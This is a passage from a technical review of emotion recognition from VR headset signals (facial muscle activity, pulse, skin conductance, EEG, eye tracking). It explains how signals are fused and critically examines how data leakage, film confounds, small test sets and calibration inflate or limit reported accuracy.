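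Even the 73% figure applies only to faces that were easy to read, because the filter had removed the others. Nierula and colleagues add that the game rewarded players for each face the software recognised, so players may have learned to make the faces it detects best.

### Recording the muscles under the headset

Facial electromyography (EMG) doesn't need a view of the face because electrodes on the skin pick up the small voltages that muscle fibres produce when they contract. Nierula and colleagues used a commercial mask, the emteqPRO, which fits under a headset and has seven channels. Three pairs cover the left and right sides of the face, and one electrode sits in the centre of the brow.

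| Muscle | What it moves | Emotions it often accompanies |
|---|---|---|
| Corrugator supercilii | Lowers the brows | Anger, sadness, fear |
| Frontalis | Raises the inner and outer brows | Surprise, sadness, fear |
| Orbicularis oculi | Raises the cheeks, tightens the eyelids | Happiness, anger |
| Zygomaticus major | Pulls up the corners of the lips | Happiness |

The sensors can't separate the inner and outer parts of the frontalis, so they can miss the difference between sadness, which usually raises only the inner brows, and surprise, which raises the outer brows too. An earlier team using the same mask reached a macro-F1 of up to 0.86, but it was classifying simple movements such as a frown or a smile. Most of those use one main muscle, while emotions usually combine several.

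Nierula and colleagues asked 20 people in headsets to copy the facial expressions in 35 photographs, five for each of the six emotions and five neutral. Before each photograph, participants saw the name of the emotion for two seconds so that they could try to feel it. They then held the expression for six seconds while the mask recorded their muscle activity and three cameras filmed the lower half of their faces. One network processed the video, another processed the muscle signals, and a third combined the two. The team trained the models on 18 people and tested them on the other two.

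On those two people, the combined model reached a macro-F1 of 0.51, against 0.41 for video alone and 0.43 for EMG alone. The gains varied by emotion:

| Expression | Correct from video alone | Correct from video and EMG |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 65% | 84% |
| Happiness | 64% | 75% |
| Neutral | 48% | 51% |
| Fear | 48% | 49% |
| Sadness | 17% | 49% |
| Anger | 18% | 23% |
| Disgust | 16% | 21% |

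The pattern partly makes sense. Recognition improved most for surprise and sadness, which depend on the brows, and the cameras could not see the brows. Recognition of anger hardly improved, although anger also lowers the brows. Each row is based on only ten performances, with five photographs of each of two test people per emotion.

The 0.51 is less reliable than it looks, because the model scored 0.66 on one test person and 0.36 on the other. It was also the best result from eight combined versions, which differed in the size of the video network, the contrast of the images and how the muscle signals were encoded. The other seven scored between 0.28 and 0.42, all below EMG alone. The study therefore shows that adding video to EMG can help, but not that it usually does.

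During training, the best combined versions of the same kind of model scored about 0.95 on the validation set, a portion of the data kept out of training and used to choose between versions. Nierula and colleagues explain that these validation examples came from the same 18 people as the training examples. Muscle signals differ a good deal from person to person, so what the model had learned about those 18 was of little use for the two people it had not seen.

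The way the team divided the recordings probably widened the gap. Twenty people each copied 35 photographs, giving 700 performances. The team cut five seconds of each performance into 17 one-second windows, starting a quarter of a second apart, and paired each window with an image from each of the three cameras. That makes 51 examples per performance and 35,700 in all, almost exactly the 35,649 in the dataset. Neighbouring windows share three-quarters of their signal, and the three images show the same instant. A randomly chosen validation example would therefore usually have a near-duplicate in the training data, and the model could get it right by recognising the performance.

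The validation scores didn't help in choosing a model either. The version with the highest validation score, 0.952, got 0.29 on the two new people.

### Posed, imitated and spontaneous faces

The players in Hamburg posed their expressions, making a given face on request. Nierula and colleagues' participants imitated a face they could see, though they also tried to feel the emotion. A spontaneous expression is a reaction to something and appears without instruction. *Not all Blends are Equal* (2026) cites research that found subtle but systematic differences between acted and spontaneous expressions. A model trained on posed faces may therefore learn signs that rarely appear when someone is watching a film.

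Most faces in these datasets are posed or imitated because these are much easier to collect. The researcher knows which emotion each face is meant to show and can ask for equal numbers of each emotion. When researchers record spontaneous expressions, many people barely react, and the headset hides much of the face from anyone labeling the reaction.

Ghorbani Lohesara, Rabbouni Freitas and colleagues (2024) filmed 27 people for *HEADSET* in a studio with 62 colour cameras and 31 depth cameras. Without a headset, the participants imitated six expressions, then described pictures of animals, a baby and a landscape in their own words to bring out more natural faces. Eleven were also filmed wearing a headset, but mostly with a neutral face. The recordings are useful for reconstructing the part of a face that a headset covers, but they can't show how well software reads emotion from someone wearing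 one.

In *Exploring Spontaneous Emotion Recognition from Face Tracking in Head-Mounted Displays*, Domingo-Ajenjo, Palacios-Ibañez and colleagues recorded the spontaneous reactions of 49 people who viewed emotional images or videos while wearing a Quest Pro. They kept the 15% of moments when the face-tracking coefficients were most unusual and replayed them on an avatar, and an expert labeled the emotion the avatar's face showed. More than a third of these moments still looked neutral.

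In a test on people it had not been trained on, the model correctly identified 447 of 492 happy moments but only 53 of 362 angry ones. Across all eight classes, including neutral and "non-emotional" movements such as yawns, it got about 59% right. The task was easier than it sounds because the expert who labeled the expressions saw only an avatar driven by the same coefficients that the model used. If the headset tracked a brow incorrectly, the label and the input contained the same mistake. The model learned to predict how an expert would read the avatar, which may differ from what the wearer felt.

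*BlendME* asked headset wearers to label their own emotions in a study of micro-expressions, which, according to *Facial Micro-Expression (FME) Workshop 2026* (2026), are involuntary and occur when people try to suppress an emotion. The researchers chose 14 film clips from 37 tested in pilot studies and asked participants to watch them in a Quest Pro while hiding their feelings. Afterwards, each participant watched the film at a computer alongside an avatar replaying their own face. Software marked the moments when the face had moved, and the participant chose an emotion for each from 11 options and rated its strength.

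Anger was difficult here too, but for a different reason. No clip meant to cause anger worked on more than 47% of pilot viewers, while the best clips for happiness and disgust worked on 93%. Participants still labelled 73 of 304 marked moments as anger, more than any other emotion. After quality checks, the final set contained 112 clips from 21 people, and only three showed anger.

One of those checks accounts for part of the loss because it kept a movement only if it matched the textbook pattern for its emotion. It would discard an angry person's expression, for example, if their brows didn't lower as expected. The dataset therefore can't be used to test whether hidden emotions follow those patterns. The final labels came from what was happening in the film, although participants had also labelled their own faces. Where both labels existed, they agreed 73% of the time. In the remaining cases,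 participants had chosen something outside the six basic emotions, such as "neutral" or "anticipation".

Sribabu and colleagues followed the same protocol with 45 other people, trained a model on their movements, and tested it on posed faces from EmoHeVRDB. It identified the right emotion 32.4% of the time, far below the 73% of the model trained on posed faces. It did no better on the spontaneous faces of people outside its training data, scoring 32.2% when always giving the most common answer would have scored about 24%. The low score on posed faces may therefore not be due to a difference between spontaneous and posed expressions. The model may have had too little to learn from, since the people in its training data had been trying not to show what they felt.

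## What do heart and skin signals add, and how are signals combined?

Cameras miss feelings that don't show on the face. Researchers therefore add sensors for signals such as heartbeat and sweating, which people find harder to control than their facial expressions. These signals carry some information about arousal and much less about valence, and measuring most of them requires a device that the headset doesn't include.

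### What each sensor measures

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the chest. Each beat produces a sharp spike, so software can time the gap between beats to within a few thousandths of a second. A wristband or smartwatch instead shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back. That amount drops slightly whenever a pulse of blood arrives. Optical sensors are easier to wear, but moving the wrist disturbs the reading.

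Heart rate variability is how much the gaps between heartbeats differ, which they do slightly even at rest. One common measure is the square root of the average squared difference between each gap and the next. If four gaps last 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds, the differences are 50, −60 and 50. Their squares average 2,867, so the variability is about 54 milliseconds.

The sympathetic nerves, which also widen the pupils, speed the heart up, and the vagus nerve slows it down. The vagus nerve's effect weakens as a person breathes in and strengthens as they breathe out, which makes the gaps between heartbeats uneven. Under stress the vagus nerve has less influence, so the heart tends to beat faster and more evenly. Alghoul and colleagues found that the part of this variability that follows breathing was 44% higher while people relaxed on a virtual beach than during an arithmetic test, and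 109% higher when the room also smelled of the beach. Slow breathing also raises this measure, so some of the increase may come from how people breathe once they stop doing arithmetic.

Electrodermal activity depends only on the sympathetic nerves, which activate the sweat glands in the palms and fingers. Sweat conducts electricity, so a tiny current passes more easily between two electrodes on the skin. Conductance starts to rise one to three seconds after a fright and takes longer to fall back. The same nerves narrow the small blood vessels in the fingers, so the skin slowly cools. Heat and exercise affect both skin conductance and skin temperature.

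Electroencephalography (EEG) measures faint voltages on the scalp that large groups of brain cells produce together. Researchers measure the signal's strength in several frequency bands and how closely the rhythms at different electrodes are synchronized. Blinks and face muscles produce much larger voltages than the brain does, and a headset gets in the way of the electrodes. *CEAP-360VR* left EEG out because good recordings are hard to get from someone wearing a headset.

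All current headsets measure head movement, and some film the eyes and face, but researchers usually have to add sensors for other signals. Qu and colleagues put a sensor on a finger. Alghoul and colleagues combined a Quest 2 with a wristband and a chest strap. *AVDOS-VR* (Gnacek, Quintero and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of mask as Nierula and colleagues, with a pulse sensor at the forehead as well as muscle sensors. *Affective computing in virtual reality* (Marín-Morales, Higuera-Trujillo and colleagues, 2018) used nine electrodes on the scalp and two on the chest. Pulse is the easiest of these signals to measure outside a laboratory, because many people already wear a smartwatch.

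### Why arousal should be easier to read than valence

Like pupil size, heart rate and sweating indicate little about valence, because both can rise on a roller coaster or at the sight of an intruder.

Marín-Morales and colleagues found, as expected, that heart measurements were more useful for recognising arousal than valence. They analysed 38 people who each spent a minute and a half in each of four versions of a virtual room, with light, colours and shapes meant to produce the four quadrants of Russell's circle. They condensed 209 brain and heart measurements into 19, three of them from the heart, and used a selection procedure to keep the useful ones. The procedure kept all three heart measurements for arousal and none for valence.

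The model was right 75.00% of the time for arousal and 71.21% for valence, compared with about 61% and 56% for always giving the more common answer. On five people the team had set aside, it got 14 of 20 ratings right for each dimension. Most of this accuracy probably came from the brain signals, which supplied the six highest-ranked measurements for both dimensions. Brain signals were also the most informative in *MAD* (2026), a dataset with complete recordings from 17 people, and heart, eye and muscle signals added further information.

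Heart signals were less informative in AVDOS-VR, where Gnacek and colleagues showed 37 people 30 half-minute clips in a virtual cinema, ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant. Neither average heart rate nor its variability differed significantly among the three kinds of clip. In tests on people outside the training data, models using only heart features reached a best F1 of 0.55 for arousal (two classes) and 0.36 for valence (three classes), barely above the 0.50 and 0.33 expected from guessing. Models using facial muscle activity reached 0.78 and 0.79, and even those using motion sensors reached 0.65 and 0.57.

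The failure on arousal is surprising, since the heart should respond to it. The team chose the clips mainly to differ in valence, and for arousal it grouped the pleasant and unpleasant clips together and compared them with the neutral ones. The half-minute clips may also have been too mild to change the heartbeat much.

Alghoul and colleagues' models, which used only the wrist pulse, did slightly better on valence (average F1 0.63, AUC 0.69) than on arousal (best F1 0.59), which seems to reverse the usual pattern. But the models learned from just three situations: reading a book, doing arithmetic under time pressure and relaxing on the scented beach. The arithmetic was the least pleasant and most activating, while the beach was the most pleasant and fairly calm, so a pulse that reflected only arousal could still predict valence. Adding a pleasant but exciting scene, such as a roller coaster,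 would separate valence from arousal.

Only the beach session took place in a headset, so two-thirds of the labelled sessions did not involve virtual reality. A model could also have learned to tell sitting with a book from looking around a beach.

### The datasets side by side

| | People analysed | What they did | Extra sensors | Label | Result on new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marín-Morales and colleagues | 38 | Viewed four virtual rooms | EEG, ECG | One rating per room | Accuracy: arousal 75.00%, valence 71.21% |
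| CEAP-360VR | 32 | Watched eight one-minute 360° videos | Wrist pulse, skin conductance and temperature | Continuous joystick rating | Accuracy: arousal 64.26%, valence 66.80% |
| AVDOS-VR | 37 | Watched 30 half-minute clips in a virtual cinema | Forehead pulse, facial muscles | Type of clip | Heart only, F1: arousal 0.55, valence 0.36 (three classes) |
| WARM-VR | 28 of 31 | Read, did arithmetic, relaxed on a virtual beach | Wrist pulse, skin conductance and temperature, ECG | One rating per session | Wrist pulse only, F1: arousal 0.59, valence 0.63 |

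The CEAP-360VR scores are averages over 32 rounds, each of which left out one participant, and are based on signals from both the headset and the wristband. They are weaker than they look because the researchers counted a rating of 5 as "high", though 5 is the centre of both scales and the joystick springs back to it. About 27% of the windows had both ratings at 5, so they counted as high arousal and high valence when the participant had reported neither.

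The weighted F1 for arousal was 0.53. A model that always answered "high" would be right 64.26% of the time and score at least 0.50, so the arousal model probably did little more than favour the more common answer.

The two-second windows were also short for body signals. They contain only two or three heartbeats, and sweating may not start to respond to an event that quickly. Gnacek and colleagues cite a recommended minimum of 30 seconds for measuring heart rate variability. They used 30-second windows and still got almost no useful information from heart signals, so longer windows alone don't solve the problem.

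The *MVRS* dataset covers 13 people aged 12 to 60, recorded with skin and forearm muscle sensors, a depth camera for body movement and a webcam inside the headset. *Emotion recognition in Virtual Reality using sensor fusion with eye tracking* (2025) covers 95 people, with brain, eye, heart, skin and temperature recordings. With 13 people, one unusual participant makes up almost 8% of the data, and splitting the participants into five test groups would leave only two or three people in each.

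### Three ways to combine signals

Early fusion puts the measurements from all sensors into one long list and trains a single model on it:

- prediction = *f*(skin measurements, eye measurements)

The model can learn from combinations of signals. For example, a wide pupil with no rise in sweating might indicate a dark scene rather than a fright. But the recordings must line up in time, and the model may fail if one sensor drops out.

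Late fusion trains a separate model for each signal and combines their answers, for example as a weighted average of probabilities:

- *p* = *w* × *p*(skin) + (1 − *w*) × *p*(eyes)

If the skin model puts the chance of excitement at 0.45 and the eye model puts it at 0.75, averaging them with equal weight gives 0.60, which the system labels "excited". The system can continue with one signal if the other fails, but it can't learn how the raw signals relate to each other.

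Attention-based fusion calculates new weights for every window. A network summarises each signal as a list of numbers, *z*, and also gives it a relevance score, *s*:

- weight of a signal = *e*^*s* ÷ the sum of *e*^*s* over all signals
- combined summary = weight(skin) × *z*(skin) + weight(eyes) × *z*(eyes)

With scores of 0 for skin and 2 for eyes, the weights are 0.12 and 0.88. If the finger sensor slips, a well-trained network can lower the skin score for that window. It has to learn this from examples, which is difficult with data from only a few dozen participants.

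Combining two weak models helps when they make different mistakes. Suppose a skin model gives each window a score that averages 0 for calm windows and 1 for excited ones, with a bell-shaped spread (standard deviation) of 1 around each average. If the two kinds of window are equally common and every score above 0.5 counts as "excited", the model is right 69% of the time. Suppose a pulse model works equally well. Averaging the two scores leaves the averages at 0 and 1, but errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the spread shrinks:

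- spread of the combined score = √((1 + *r*) ÷ 2)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two models' errors, which is 1 if they always make the same errors and 0 if their errors are unrelated.

| Correlation of errors | Spread | Accuracy of the combined model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 72% |
| 0 | 0.71 | 76% |

The sympathetic nerves partly control pupils, pulse and sweating, and mental effort can affect all three. Their errors should therefore overlap, which limits the gain from combining them. In CEAP-360VR, the wristband signals alone gave 65.69% for valence and 62.17% for arousal, while gaze, head movement and pupils gave 62.68% and 62.43%. Combining all the signals added only one to two points to the better of the two. Signals with less in common might add more, which is a reason to try pairings like the one in *Emotion-Aware Virtual Reality Through Multimodal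 ECG and Postural Fusion*.

Adding signals can also make a model worse. When Gnacek and colleagues combined all the mask's sensors, the best scores were 0.78 for arousal and 0.77 for valence, no better than with facial muscle activity alone. The full set had 318 features, including 42 nearly useless ones from the heart, and a model trained on that many features from only 37 people can fit noise.

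In the MVRS results, body movement alone gave 97.66% accuracy across five emotions. Early fusion was no real improvement, at 97.76%. Late fusion, by majority vote among the movement, eye and body-signal models, gave at most 89.95%, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. All these figures are probably inflated, because the team pooled everyone's data before splitting it into five parts and describes no step to keep each person's data in the same part.

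### Inside the MMTED model

Qu and colleagues report some of the highest scores for combined signals in virtual reality. Their model, MMTED (Multi-Modal Temporal Emotion Detector), assigns one of eight emotion categories, one for each combination of high or low valence, arousal and dominance. The labels come from the study's 12-item emotion scale. The model works in four steps:

1. Correct the skin conductance signal for the person's baseline and put it on a common scale.
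2. Pass it through two layers of small filters, which pick up short patterns such as a sudden rise, and then through a transformer.
3. Pass the eye signals through a separate transformer.
4. Join the two outputs, average them over time and convert the result into eight probabilities.

The transformers use attention to weigh different moments within each signal. The network then simply joins the signals, as in early fusion, but it uses learned summaries instead of raw measurements.

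On the team's own 38 participants, accuracy was 82.15% with the skin signal alone, 84.76% with the eye signals alone and 89.27% with both. Always choosing the most common category would give about 18%. Without attention, the combined model scored 86.46%. MMTED scored 85.52% on VREED with four categories, and 85.29% on the two datasets pooled.

These scores don't measure how well the model would do on a new person, because the random 80/20 split did not separate participants. For a typical test recording, the training data included seven or eight other recordings from the same person, and recordings of about 29 other people watching the same video. Like Niksa and colleagues' model, MMTED could have recognised the video from the gaze path and then predicted the rating most viewers gave. Five-fold cross-validation gave a similar 90.76%, but the team describes the same kind of split, so the agreement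 shows only that the result doesn't depend on one favourable random split.

Yang and colleagues' model, which used only gaze and pupil data, was right 31% of the time with seven classes when tested on new people. Qu and colleagues' eye model was right 84.76% of the time with eight. The studies used different videos, labels and signals, but much of the gap probably comes from how they split their data into training and test sets.

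It is also unclear how much of the last few percentage points of accuracy comes from fusion. Qu and colleagues tried six combinations of learning rate (how far the model adjusts at each training step) and loss function (the rule for scoring its errors). Accuracy ranged from 75.84% to 89.27%, and their headline figure is the highest of the six. They describe only a training set and a test set, so they seem to have picked the best setting using the test data.

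Raising the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.0007 lowered the score by 13 points, about three times the 4.5 points gained by adding skin signals to eye signals. The comparison favours the combined model unless the single-signal models were tuned as carefully. *Virtual reality-induced emotion recognition with deep learning-based multimodal physiological feature fusion* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) guards against this with nested cross-validation, in which inner rounds choose the settings and separate outer rounds produce the score.

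### What calibration asks of a new user

Calibration is meant to remove differences between people's resting levels. If one person's skin conductance rises from 2 microsiemens at rest to 3 during a fright, and another's rises from 8 to 9 during the same fright, subtracting each person's resting level gives a rise of 1 for both.

Qu and colleagues present baseline calibration as part of MMTED, but they don't specify which readings served as the baseline, and they report no comparison without it. The results therefore don't show how much calibration helps, or how long a new user would have to sit still before the system worked.

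Other teams' methods would require different preparation from that user. Marín-Morales and colleagues rescaled each left-out person's data using the typical values of the other participants. Such a system could start at once, but it would not remove differences in resting level between people. The mask that Gnacek and colleagues used has a short calibration routine. In *Deep-Learning-Derived Facial Electromyogram Signatures of Emotion in Immersive Virtual Reality (bWell)*, participants smiled as widely as they could, frowned and raised their eyebrows, holding each expression for a few seconds with a neutral face in between. This calibrates the muscle signals but doesn't establish a resting pulse or sweat level.

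Gnacek and colleagues rescaled each person's signals using the average and spread of the whole session, including the pleasant, neutral and unpleasant clips. A headset could do this only after its wearer had been through a range of emotional scenes. The models were tested on people they had not trained on, but the rescaling still used each of those people's full recordings. Even with this help, the heart features scored close to chance.

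Resting readings also go out of date as the room warms up or sweat collects under the electrodes, so a long session would need more than one. If the baseline is recorded while someone is nervous about putting on a headset for the first time, ordinary tension later in the session could look like calm.

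## How accurate are the systems on new people and new scenes?

Published scores for recognising emotion from headset recordings and similar signals range from about 30% to more than 90%. The table lists the main results so far, starting with the tests whose data were most similar to the training data.

| Work | Signal | Classes | Score without learning | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MVRS* | Body movement | 5 | 20% if equally common | Random part of everyone's data | 97.66% |
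| Qu and colleagues | Skin, eyes | 8 | About 18% | Random part of everyone's data | 89.27% |
| Niksa and colleagues | Gaze path | 4 | About 25% | Random part of everyone's data | 75.0% |
| Marín-Morales and colleagues | Brain, heart | 2 (arousal) | About 61% | New people, same rooms | 75.00% |
| Ortmann and colleagues | Face, posed | 7 | About 14% | New people, same seven expressions | 73.02% |
| Alghoul and colleagues | Wrist pulse | 2 (valence) | About 0.5 | New people, same tasks | 0.63 |
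| Gnacek and colleagues | Heart | 2 (arousal) | 0.50 | New people, same clips | 0.55 |
| Yang and colleagues | Eye movement, periocular video | 7 | About 25% | New people, same clips | 0.52 |
| Sribabu and colleagues | Face, spontaneous | 6 | About 24% | New people, same clips | 32.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | Eye movement alone | 7 | About 25% | New people, same clips | 0.30 |
| Yang and colleagues | Eye movement, periocular video | 7 | About 20% | New people and clips, after brief calibration | 0.62 |

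Percentages are accuracy and decimals are F1 scores, so a comparison between the two is rough.

Raw scores don't show how much a model learned. Two models in the table score 75%, but the baseline is 61% for one and 25% for the other. Dividing each model's gain over its baseline by the largest possible gain puts the scores on one scale. The result is 36% for Marín-Morales and colleagues' arousal model, 67% for Niksa and colleagues' gaze model, 87% for Qu and colleagues' model, and 11% for Sribabu and colleagues' face model.

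The type of test partly explains this order, because some tests let a model benefit from recordings or films that were in its training data. Many test sets are also so small that chance shifts the score by several points. The number of classes doesn't explain the order, since the model with eight classes did far better than the one with six.

### Neighbouring windows in training and test data

Suppose a smartwatch records someone's pulse for six minutes and the wearer rates the whole session "calm". A random split inflates the score as follows:

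1. The researchers cut the session into 36 windows of ten seconds and label every one "calm".
2. They shuffle the windows from all sessions and all people, and set aside a random fifth for testing.
3. One test window starts at 2 minutes 10 seconds. The windows just before and after it each had an 80% chance of going into training, so the chance that at least one did is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%.
4. That neighbour has nearly the same heart rate, the same strap tightness and the same posture, and it carries the same label.
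5. A model can therefore get the test window right by matching it to its neighbour, without having learned anything about calmness that holds for another person or another day.

This is a form of data leakage, where information about the test answers reaches the model during training. Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski (2026), in *Take it Personally*, warn against it for pulse data and use two splits that avoid it. One keeps all of a person's data for testing, and the other divides each person's recordings by full days, with the test days after the training days.

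The recordings come from 48 people who wore a smartwatch for four weeks in everyday life, not in virtual reality. The team first trained a network on 2.2 million unlabelled ten-second windows from 22 of them, to teach it what pulse signals generally look like. They then used 3,066 labelled windows from 24 others, who had reported whether they felt an intense emotion at a specific moment a few minutes earlier.

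To check the pulse recordings, the team had the network tell stillness from movement in people it had not trained on. It reached a macro-F1 of up to 0.88, against 0.49 for guessing, so the recordings were good enough to show whether people were moving. The same approach did no better than guessing at detecting whether new people had felt something intense, scoring 0.45 to 0.46 against 0.46.

Recognizing emotions is harder in everyday life than in a laboratory, where everyone sits still and watches emotionally strong film clips, so the near-chance result doesn't apply directly to headsets. Kunc and colleagues report scores only for the two strict splits, so it is unclear how much higher the scores would have been with a random split.

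Studies in other fields give an idea of how much the way researchers split their data can change measured accuracy. In *Sneaky emotions*, Moreno-Alcayde, Traver and Leiva (2023) report that the performance of models reading emotion from brain signals can range from about 50% to 90% depending on the split. *CoupleFlow* (2026) uses brain signals to identify which speaker a listener is attending to. Accuracy was 16.7 to 31.5 points higher when training and test windows came from the same trials. Keeping whole trials apart but letting training and test trials share the same stories raised accuracy by at most two points.

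Overlap between windows makes the leak worse. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) gives a formula for it:

- shared part of two consecutive windows = (window length − step) ÷ window length

When a window of 700 readings moves forward one reading at a time, neighbouring windows share 99.86% of their data. Raising the step from 2 readings to 100 lowered the score on a random split by a median of 0.256 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that drop may be because a larger step also leaves fewer windows to train on.

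The leak is sometimes small. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a collection of brain recordings made with light, compares shuffled trials with trials kept in consecutive blocks of time. Average accuracy was 59.9% with shuffling and 58.6% with blocks, and four of the 23 tasks accounted for most of the drop. The result may differ from the hearing task's because shuffling whole trials doesn't put pieces of one trial in both the training and test sets.

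It is hard to tell how many published scores have this problem. *Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (Kukhilava, Tsmindashvili and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 216 papers on recognising emotion from brain signals. Researchers tested on people who had also supplied training data in 35.7% of the experiments, and on new people in 45.2%. The papers gave too little information to classify the other 19.1%. Testing on a known person is legitimate if whole trials are kept out of training, as they were in many of those studies, but readers cannot check the experiments in the last group.

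### Recognising the film instead of the viewer

Testing on people left out of training prevents leakage between neighbouring windows of the same recording, but it leaves the stimulus confound, where a model can recognise the film those people watched and give that film's usual label.

The clearest measurement in virtual reality comes from Spont-VR, a set of recordings that Sribabu and colleagues made to train SpontNet, an expression model that runs on the headset. As in *BlendME*, the 45 participants hid their feelings while watching 14 film clips and later labelled an avatar replay of their own faces. The clips covered six emotions, with two clips for each and a third for anger and for surprise. After each clip, participants also named their emotion in the headset and rated its strength.

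A trained annotator assigned the final labels by combining what the viewer had reported in the headset, the viewer's labels from the replay, the emotion that pilot viewers had assigned to the clip, reaction moments marked by three other annotators, and the interval in which software had detected movement. This produced 5,602 labelled movements, of which 5,314 had an emotion label. Of those, 2,858 were brief expressions with a median length of about a third of a second, and 2,456 were longer. The other 288 movements expressed nothing.

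SpontNet takes about seven seconds of facial coefficients as input. Separate small networks summarise the brow, eye area, cheeks, lips and jaw, and another stage weighs the five summaries against each other. The model then predicts whether an expression occurred, whether it was brief or long, and which emotion it showed. Sribabu and colleagues tested it on each of 45 people after training it on the other 44.

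The model was reasonably good at detecting that an expression had occurred, with a macro-F1 of 0.685 against 0.480 for always giving the most common answer. It named the emotion correctly 32.2% of the time (95% interval 28.3% to 36.2%), but its macro-F1 for emotion was only 0.146. Random guessing among six classes would give about 0.16, so the model probably got its slight edge in accuracy by favouring the common emotions.

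A classifier given only the timeline of what was playing, with no facial data, was right 70.3% of the time. A model given both was right 43.3% of the time. It could have matched the 70.3% by using the timeline alone, so the facial data seems to have interfered with training.

Part of the 70.3% was built into the labels, because the annotator used each clip's pilot emotion when deciding what a movement meant. But viewers' own reports would also tend to follow the film, because film-makers and researchers choose such clips for their reliable effect. Any model that can identify the clip can therefore score far above chance without detecting a feeling. SpontNet may have scored so low partly because its test gave it no timeline and left out the headset's seven eye coefficients, which could have helped it recognise the clip.

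*Modelling the Interplay of Eye-Tracking Temporal Dynamics and Personality for Emotion Detection* (2025) reports a similar result without VR headsets. Participants watched actors express emotions, then rated the emotion they saw and the one they felt. A classifier given only the actor's intended emotion was already good at predicting the emotion participants saw. A network that also used eye tracking was better at predicting the emotion they felt.

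In *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, Xu and Plataniotis (2026) measured how much the accuracy of emotion recognition from brain signals depends on films the models saw in training. They used three published models and two datasets in which researchers had given each film a fixed emotion. They first checked whether the models' internal summaries revealed which film a person was watching. A simple classifier could identify the film from those summaries 6 to 15 times as often as guessing would.

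They then retrained each model's final stage, which predicts emotions from the summaries, without some of the people and some of the films. They tested it on the held-out people twice, once with films used in the retraining and once with films left out of it. The people and the training data were the same in both tests, so the difference in accuracy measures how much it helped to have trained on the same films.

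One model scored 81.76% at telling positive from negative films when the films were familiar and 61.01% when they were unfamiliar, where guessing gives 50%. Across all models and tasks, scores fell by 2 to 44 points on unfamiliar films, after a correction for effects of the procedure itself. The true drop may be larger, because the earlier stages of each model had trained on every film.

Kukhilava and colleagues' own experiments fit this explanation. They tested four networks on new people in six datasets. In the four datasets that use ratings of valence and arousal, the networks barely improved on trivial baselines, if at all. In the two that assign a fixed emotion to each film, the best network reached a weighted F1 of 0.52 against 0.34 for the baseline in one, and 0.42 against 0.24 in the other. Recognising the film may not be the only reason for these larger gains, because the films in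 those two datasets may also have produced clearer emotions.

### Small test sets

Even a fair test gives an imprecise score if it is small. The usual margin of error for an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent trials is:

- margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

A fifth of Qu and colleagues' 366 recordings is about 73. If a model is right on 89% of 73 trials, for example, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 ÷ 73), or about 7 points either way. The true accuracy could plausibly be from 82% to 96%, and most reported gains from adding a sensor or a new network layer are smaller than that 7-point margin.

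Cutting recordings into more windows increases the sample size without adding much information. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) explains that 600 windows of brain signals from 30 people still count as 30 independent units when the claim is about new people. Ortmann and colleagues' test had 378 examples from eight people. Treating those examples as independent gives a margin of error of about 4.5 points around the 73%. If results within a person have a correlation of even 0.1, a standard correction reduces the 378 examples to the equivalent of about 67, and the margin grows to nearly 11 points. Eight people are also too few to estimate that correlation well.

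Many teams train a model in rounds and keep the round that does best on the test data. This also inflates accuracy, especially on small test sets, where chance affects the scores more. Xu and Plataniotis shuffled the training labels so that there was nothing to learn, then ran the three models in the usual way. On the task where guessing gives 50%, the models still scored between 54.7% and 61.7%, with higher scores on the smaller test sets.

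### Moving between datasets, devices and labels

A product would face different people, scenes, sensors and labels at once. *FEEL* gathered 19 public datasets of skin conductance and pulse and ran 16 kinds of model on them, always testing on new people. It reduced every label to high or low arousal and positive or negative valence.

The best score varied widely between datasets. For WESAD, in which people read, watched funny clips, gave a stressful speech and meditated, the best F1 for valence was 0.98. The labels came from the activity, so a model only had to distinguish speaking under pressure from meditating. For CEAP-360VR, the one dataset of people watching virtual reality videos, the best F1 was 0.62 for valence and 0.56 for arousal, both from skin conductance. Even these scores are slightly inflated, because each is the best of many models.

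The team then trained models on one group of datasets and tested them on another:

| Trained on | Tested on | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday life | Laboratory | 0.79 |
| Everyday life | Other everyday datasets | 0.49 |
| Empatica E4, a research wristband | Custom wristband | 0.82 |
| Laboratory sensors | Empatica E4 | 0.73 |
| Labels from experts | Self-report labels | 0.76 |
| Labels from the stimulus | Self-report labels | 0.63 |

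Oddly, models trained on everyday data did better on laboratory data than on other everyday data. The researchers attribute this to how much everyday recordings vary. The comparison is uneven, because they tried only two kinds of model within a group but several more between groups, and reported the highest score each time. Some groups contain a single dataset. Only one dataset, of 38 people in mock job interviews, has expert labels, and only one uses a custom wristband, so the figures for those groups may reflect the peculiarities of one study.

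The last row matters most for headsets because researchers often label a clip by the emotion it should produce, while a product has to estimate what its user would report. The best F1 any model reached in going from the intended emotion to the reported one was 0.63.

### What personal calibration recovers

Adapting a model to its user raises scores, though the size of the gain depends heavily on where the calibration data comes from.

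Kunc and colleagues calibrated models on each person's early days and tested them on that person's later days. A model trained only on other people scored 0.42 to 0.44, below the 0.49 from guessing. Adding the person's early days to everyone else's data gave 0.44 to 0.47, and training on the early days alone gave 0.53 to 0.54. Training on a person's own data therefore improved the score by about 0.1, but the result was only about 0.05 above guessing. Training on the 22 other people's unlabelled recordings added nothing. Results varied a good deal between people, although the personal model beat guessing by more than chance would explain.

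Smart glasses have produced much higher scores. In *An Intelligent Decision Support System for Emotion Monitoring using Microscopic Fixational Dynamics*, Shen, Deng and colleagues (2026) filmed the eyes of 60 people at 500 frames per second to capture the tiny movements that continue while someone looks at a fixed point. The model distinguished joy, pleasure, sadness and anger with an F1 of 75.5% on new people. Calibrating on 10% of a new user's data raised that to 83.6%, and using 20% added little.

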